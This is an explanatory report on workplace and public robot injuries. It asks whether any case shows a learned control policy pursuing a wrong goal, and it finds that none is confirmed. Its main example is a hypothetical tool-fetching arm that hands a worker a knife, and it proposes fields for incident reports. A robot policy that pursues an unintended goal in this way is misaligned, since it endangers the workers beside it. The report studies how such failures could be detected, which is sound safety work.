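The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, reproduces OSHA's account of a fatal accident on 29 March 2018. A 63-year-old employee entered a cell to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment to check that the problem was fixed. The employee watched the cell's three robots complete two cycles without trouble. During the third cycle, the employee stepped into one robot's area, and the arm came down and pushed the employee's head onto a jig, a device for holding parts.

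Other cases are very similar. At a car-parts plant in Alabama in 2016, a 20-year-old worker went into a stopped cell to clear a sensor fault, and the robot restarted and crushed her. OSHA found that the company had no procedures to prevent machinery from starting up during maintenance, according to Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* (2016). SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes how an 18-year-old died in December 2024 while cleaning a sensor inside an enclosure, when a coworker who didn't know he was there reset the machine. Working on a sensor can also set off the robot directly. In a Michigan death that Michigan State University investigated, the arm began to move after the worker handled a sensor connector.

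A conventional program and a person inside the cell are enough to explain all of these accidents. Layne's main remedy for traditional robots is to keep people out of the guarded area and shut off and lock the power before anyone goes in for maintenance. Neither measure helps with a handover, where the worker has to be close to a powered arm.

Most injuries are much less severe. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,076 claims, the largest collection of robot injury claims so far. In 85% of them, the worker needed only medical treatment or missed no more than a week of work. About 58% of the injuries came from contact with objects or equipment, 21% from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, and 11% from falls, slips and trips. In 19% of the claims, the robot had no power at the time. Temporary employment agencies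 accounted for 114 of the 158 claims in the services sector, and 98 of those 114 claims involved people working in manufacturing.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) covers the more serious accidents, with 77 from OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly caused fractures of the legs and feet. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing.

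### Whether the records identify the controller

These studies contain almost no information about how the robots were controlled. The American census had no injury code for robots, so Layne searched short written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "cobot". The descriptions leave out proprietary information such as brand names. They give the type of robot in 30 of the 41 cases, but only as a category such as welder or forklift. Layne thinks most of the robots were traditional industrial ones, which makes learned control very unlikely.

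In the Ohio study, Suresh and colleagues classified 76% of the claims as "collaborative", 3% as "autonomous/automatic" and the rest as undetermined. The "collaborative" label covers work such as welding and material handling, and the claims go back to 2001, before cobots were common, so the 76% does not show how many claims involved modern cobots, let alone learned policies. The reviewers had only one to three sentences about each accident, and in 55% of the claims they could not even tell whether the robot was in a cage.

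Warehouse accidents are no easier to classify. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* lists 20 accidents from 2019 to early 2024 under the keyword "robot", including a death from natural causes. One, at a warehousing business, is titled "Employee Injures Feet When Repeatedly Struck By Robot Pusher". The pusher may have been repeating a fixed cycle, but the title doesn't give enough detail to tell. Layne also mentions a worker who was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started moving again and crushed the worker. This accident seems similar to the maintenance accidents in robot cells.

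### Humanoid robots that hit people

Humanoid robots are better candidates because some of them run on learned policies. New Atlas reports that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree used reinforcement learning in simulation to train its H1 robot to do a flip.

But a learned policy may control a robot's joints without choosing what the robot does. In a martial-arts show, an operator may trigger a kick by remote control, or the robot may replay a recorded routine. In both cases, a learned policy may move the joints so that the robot follows the routine without falling over. Researchers have trained such policies to imitate kung fu on Unitree's smaller G1. If the robot performs the kick accurately and hits a spectator, the policy has worked as its trainers intended, and the mistake was letting the spectator stand within reach.

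This may well describe an accident at a science museum in Xiangyang, China, where a Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face and she lost four teeth. The accident attracted wide attention in August 2026, but *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026), a report in the newspaper 羊城晚报, dates it to 12 November 2025. According to local officials, the robot was rehearsing and staff misjudged the safe distance. The museum also said that the operator had operated the robot incorrectly, according to the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). The operator was still in training. The family repeatedly asked for training records and got none.

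The OECD keeps a monitor of AI incidents, with AI-generated summaries and explanations. Its entry *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* attributes the harm partly to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior". That is hard to reconcile with the account from the museum, which was closer to the event and said a person was controlling the robot.

In June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi hit a boy in the stomach with a spinning kick. Children stood close by with no solid barrier in front of them. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended". If so, the policy's goal was not the problem. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot only as a likely G1.

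According to 中国新闻周刊, a robot at a Chengdu shopping centre left its preset path in February 2026, moved towards the crowd and knocked over an elderly spectator, who was bruised. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* calls this a malfunction but does not identify the type of controller. The preset path suggests a programmed route, which a robot can leave for ordinary reasons, such as an error in estimating its position.

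There is even less evidence about a G1 that kicked an engineer during a motion-imitation test in December 2025. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) collects press reports with an AI-generated explanation for each. One explanation mentions advanced learning algorithms and another a fault in measuring distance, but neither cites an investigation. If the robot was copying a person's kick, it probably performed the kick correctly and the engineer was too close.

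Accounts can also conflict about what the robot did. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) describes an H1 humanoid robot attacking someone who held out a hand at a festival in Tianjin in February 2025, and attributes this to "a programming or sensor error". heise online's *Malfunction* describes what seems to be the same event as a robot moving towards a crowd before security staff pulled it away.

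Video often cannot show whether a robot or a person was in control. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that people were questioning how autonomous Tesla's Optimus robots were after one fell over while handing out water bottles in Miami in December 2025.

### Robots that thrashed while hanging

Two videos from 2025 come closest to showing a learned policy pursuing an objective in the wrong setting. In both, an H1 humanoid robot hanging from a support suddenly flails its limbs.

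The first video, which appeared in May, shows a robot striking at engineers during a test in a Chinese factory. The engineers dodged the blows and switched it off, and nobody was hurt. Multiple reports identified the robot as an H1 (Ngo, 2025, *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?*).

A popular explanation, that the robot was trying to regain its balance and could not because it was hanging, is plausible but conjecture. Nobody with access to the robot seems to have established it. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) blames badly tuned algorithms that were trying to rebalance the robot, but names no investigator. It also infers that AI was involved from the mention of algorithms, although engineers can write a balance controller without machine learning. Fox News' *'CyberGuy': Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic*, probably about the same video,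 cites unnamed engineers and experts who blame a mixture of software and design oversight, and mentions that the robot was tethered by its head. The Western Journal's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Humans After Terrifying Error* takes its explanation from an Instagram account. heise online says only that an error in the code was the probable cause.

The second video has a better source. Cix Liv of the robot-fighting company REK posted it in July 2025 and explained, according to Futurism, that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". Liv was there and presumably knew what software was running, but this is an operator's explanation on social media, without logs. VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* notes that nobody had independently verified the clip and that some suspected a publicity stunt. Unitree did not answer Fox News'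 request for comment.

If Liv is right, the policy learned during training that pushing with the legs changes the body's posture. The same movements would have a different effect when the robot hangs in the air, so the posture would stay wrong and the policy would keep commanding corrections. Training may well not have covered this situation. *Embrace Contacts* (Zhuang and Zhao, 2025) notes that earlier humanoid research assumed that only the feet and hands touch the surroundings.

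Even then, the accident looks like a capability failure, because the policy would still be pursuing the intended goal of staying upright, with movements that no longer work. Goal misgeneralization would require the policy to have learned a different goal that coincided with balance in training, and to pursue it skilfully in the air. The robot's flailing, which nearly brought down the crane, does not look skilled.

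An engineer with the policy's weights could check whether it had learned a wrong goal by simulating an H1 hanging from a rope and running the policy many times. A wrong goal would become a serious explanation if the movements reliably achieved some other result that had always accompanied balance in training, such as a particular angle between the legs and the body, but not if the limbs moved in all directions and achieved nothing.

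The table shows whether each of the main incidents meets the conditions for a field case. None of the accounts includes logs or test results that suggest the robot had a wrong goal.

| Incident | Learned policy in control? | Skilled behaviour? | Best explanation available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in a robot cell, March 2018 | Not recorded, but very unlikely | Yes | The employee entered during a test cycle. |
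| H1 in a factory, May 2025 | Unknown | No | Conjecture about balance or a code error |
| H1 at REK, July 2025 | Yes, according to the operator | No | The operator ran a policy unsuited to a hanging robot. |
| Child in Xiangyang, November 2025 | Unknown | Yes | Staff misjudged the distance and misoperated the robot. |
| Engineer kicked by a G1, December 2025 | Unknown | Probably | None established |
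| Spectator in Chengdu, February 2026 | Unknown | No | Unspecified malfunction |
| Boy in Urumqi, June 2026 | Unknown | Yes | The robot performed its routine too close to children. |

### Why the lack of confirmed cases proves little

A manufacturer could argue that robots have injured people for decades, so a hazard missing from the records of hundreds of investigated accidents must be rare. The manufacturer might add that robot injury claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020.

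But most of those files concern a different kind of machine. The two American studies of deaths and claims end in 2017 and 2020, years before the policies that Chen and colleagues tested existed, so they provide no evidence about how often such policies injure people. The Ohio figures are also counts rather than rates, because Suresh and colleagues lacked reliable numbers of employees.

Even a modern accident could easily go unrecognised. Suppose the worker in the example cell cuts a hand on the knife and files a claim in Ohio. The claim would list the diagnosis as an open wound, the most common in the study, and the event as contact with an object. Reviewers might class the robot as fixed, collaborative, uncaged and powered. These entries would be correct but would omit that the worker had asked for a driver. If the worker wrote only "cut hand on deburring knife", a keyword search for robots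 would miss the claim.

A rough calculation shows how much the missing detail matters. Suppose 100 cells like the example cell each make 500 deliveries a day, 250 days a year. Suppose also that wrong goals cause 300 injuries a year across these cells, and that only one injury report in 100 has enough detail to reveal the cause. Investigators would then confirm three cases a year on average, with a 5% chance of confirming none. A year with no confirmed cases would therefore be compatible with about three such injuries per cell. If every report had enough detail, a year with no confirmed cases would limit the rate, with 95% confidence, to about one injury per cell every 33 years.

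Investigators may also be unable to reconstruct what happened. The trade magazine ISHN describes the death of a worker whose colleagues found her only afterwards. It remained unclear how the robot had got into her area, even though a robot's movements are much easier to establish than the objective a network has learned.

Public attention does not help much either, because it favours spectacular failures. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) describes how Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip in October 2026, and how footage spread online within days. Footage of a robot arm smoothly handing over the wrong tool in a workshop is unlikely to spread as widely.

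Counting entries in AI incident databases could instead greatly overstate the problem, if readers take them as evidence that learned systems choose to attack people. The OECD entry for the factory H1, for example, classes the event as an AI incident involving harm to people, although heise online reports no injuries and nobody has shown that a learned policy was running.

The lack of cases has some value as evidence. If robots running learned policies were already working beside many people and often handing them blades, workers would complain and employers would probably notice. But wrong deliveries could be frequent and still produce few records, since most would involve a harmless tool and delay the worker by only a few seconds.

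### What an incident report should contain

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* calls for more detailed and structured accident descriptions. Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number, which would help with conventional machines. But two identical arms can run policies trained on different data, so a report about a learned policy also needs to identify the exact version of its weights.

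The table lists the most useful information, with invented entries for the example cell.

| What to record | Question it helps to answer | Entry for the example cell |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a program, a person or a learned policy was in control, and which version | Was a learned policy choosing the movements? | Learned policy, version 3 |
| The request and the approved description of the task | What should the robot have done? | Bring the torque driver |
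| Images, sensor readings and commands from the last minute | Was the movement skilled, and was the right object visible? | Both tools in clear view, no hesitation |
| The layout and the people, compared with those in training | What had changed? | Driver and knife swapped; seated, left-handed worker |
| Repeat trials that change one thing at a time | Which goal explains the behaviour? | The arm went to slot 1 in ten out of ten trials, with four different tools there |
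| Number of similar requests since the change | How often does this happen? | Two wrong deliveries in two requests for the driver |

The repeat trials matter most, because logs alone may fit several explanations. The trials require the weights that were running at the time of the accident, so the employer should save a copy before the supplier installs an update. Someone should also photograph the rack before anybody tidies it, because people may naturally put the driver back in slot 1, which would remove the best evidence of the cause.

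Keeping the images is harder because continuous recording of workers is intrusive, and the recording duty in the Machinery Regulation might not cover a policy that only fetches tools. A reasonable compromise is to store the last minute of data and keep it only when the arm stops unexpectedly or someone presses a button to report a problem. The button is essential because the arm may deliver the wrong tool without stopping unexpectedly.

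Near misses would provide evidence much sooner than injuries. If a tag reader blocks mismatched tools in the example cell, it can also log each mismatch with the request and an image of the rack. A few weeks of these logs could show that nearly all the wrong deliveries come from slot 1. Estimating how common the problem is across workplaces would require employers to share these logs and report the total number of deliveries as well as the wrong ones.
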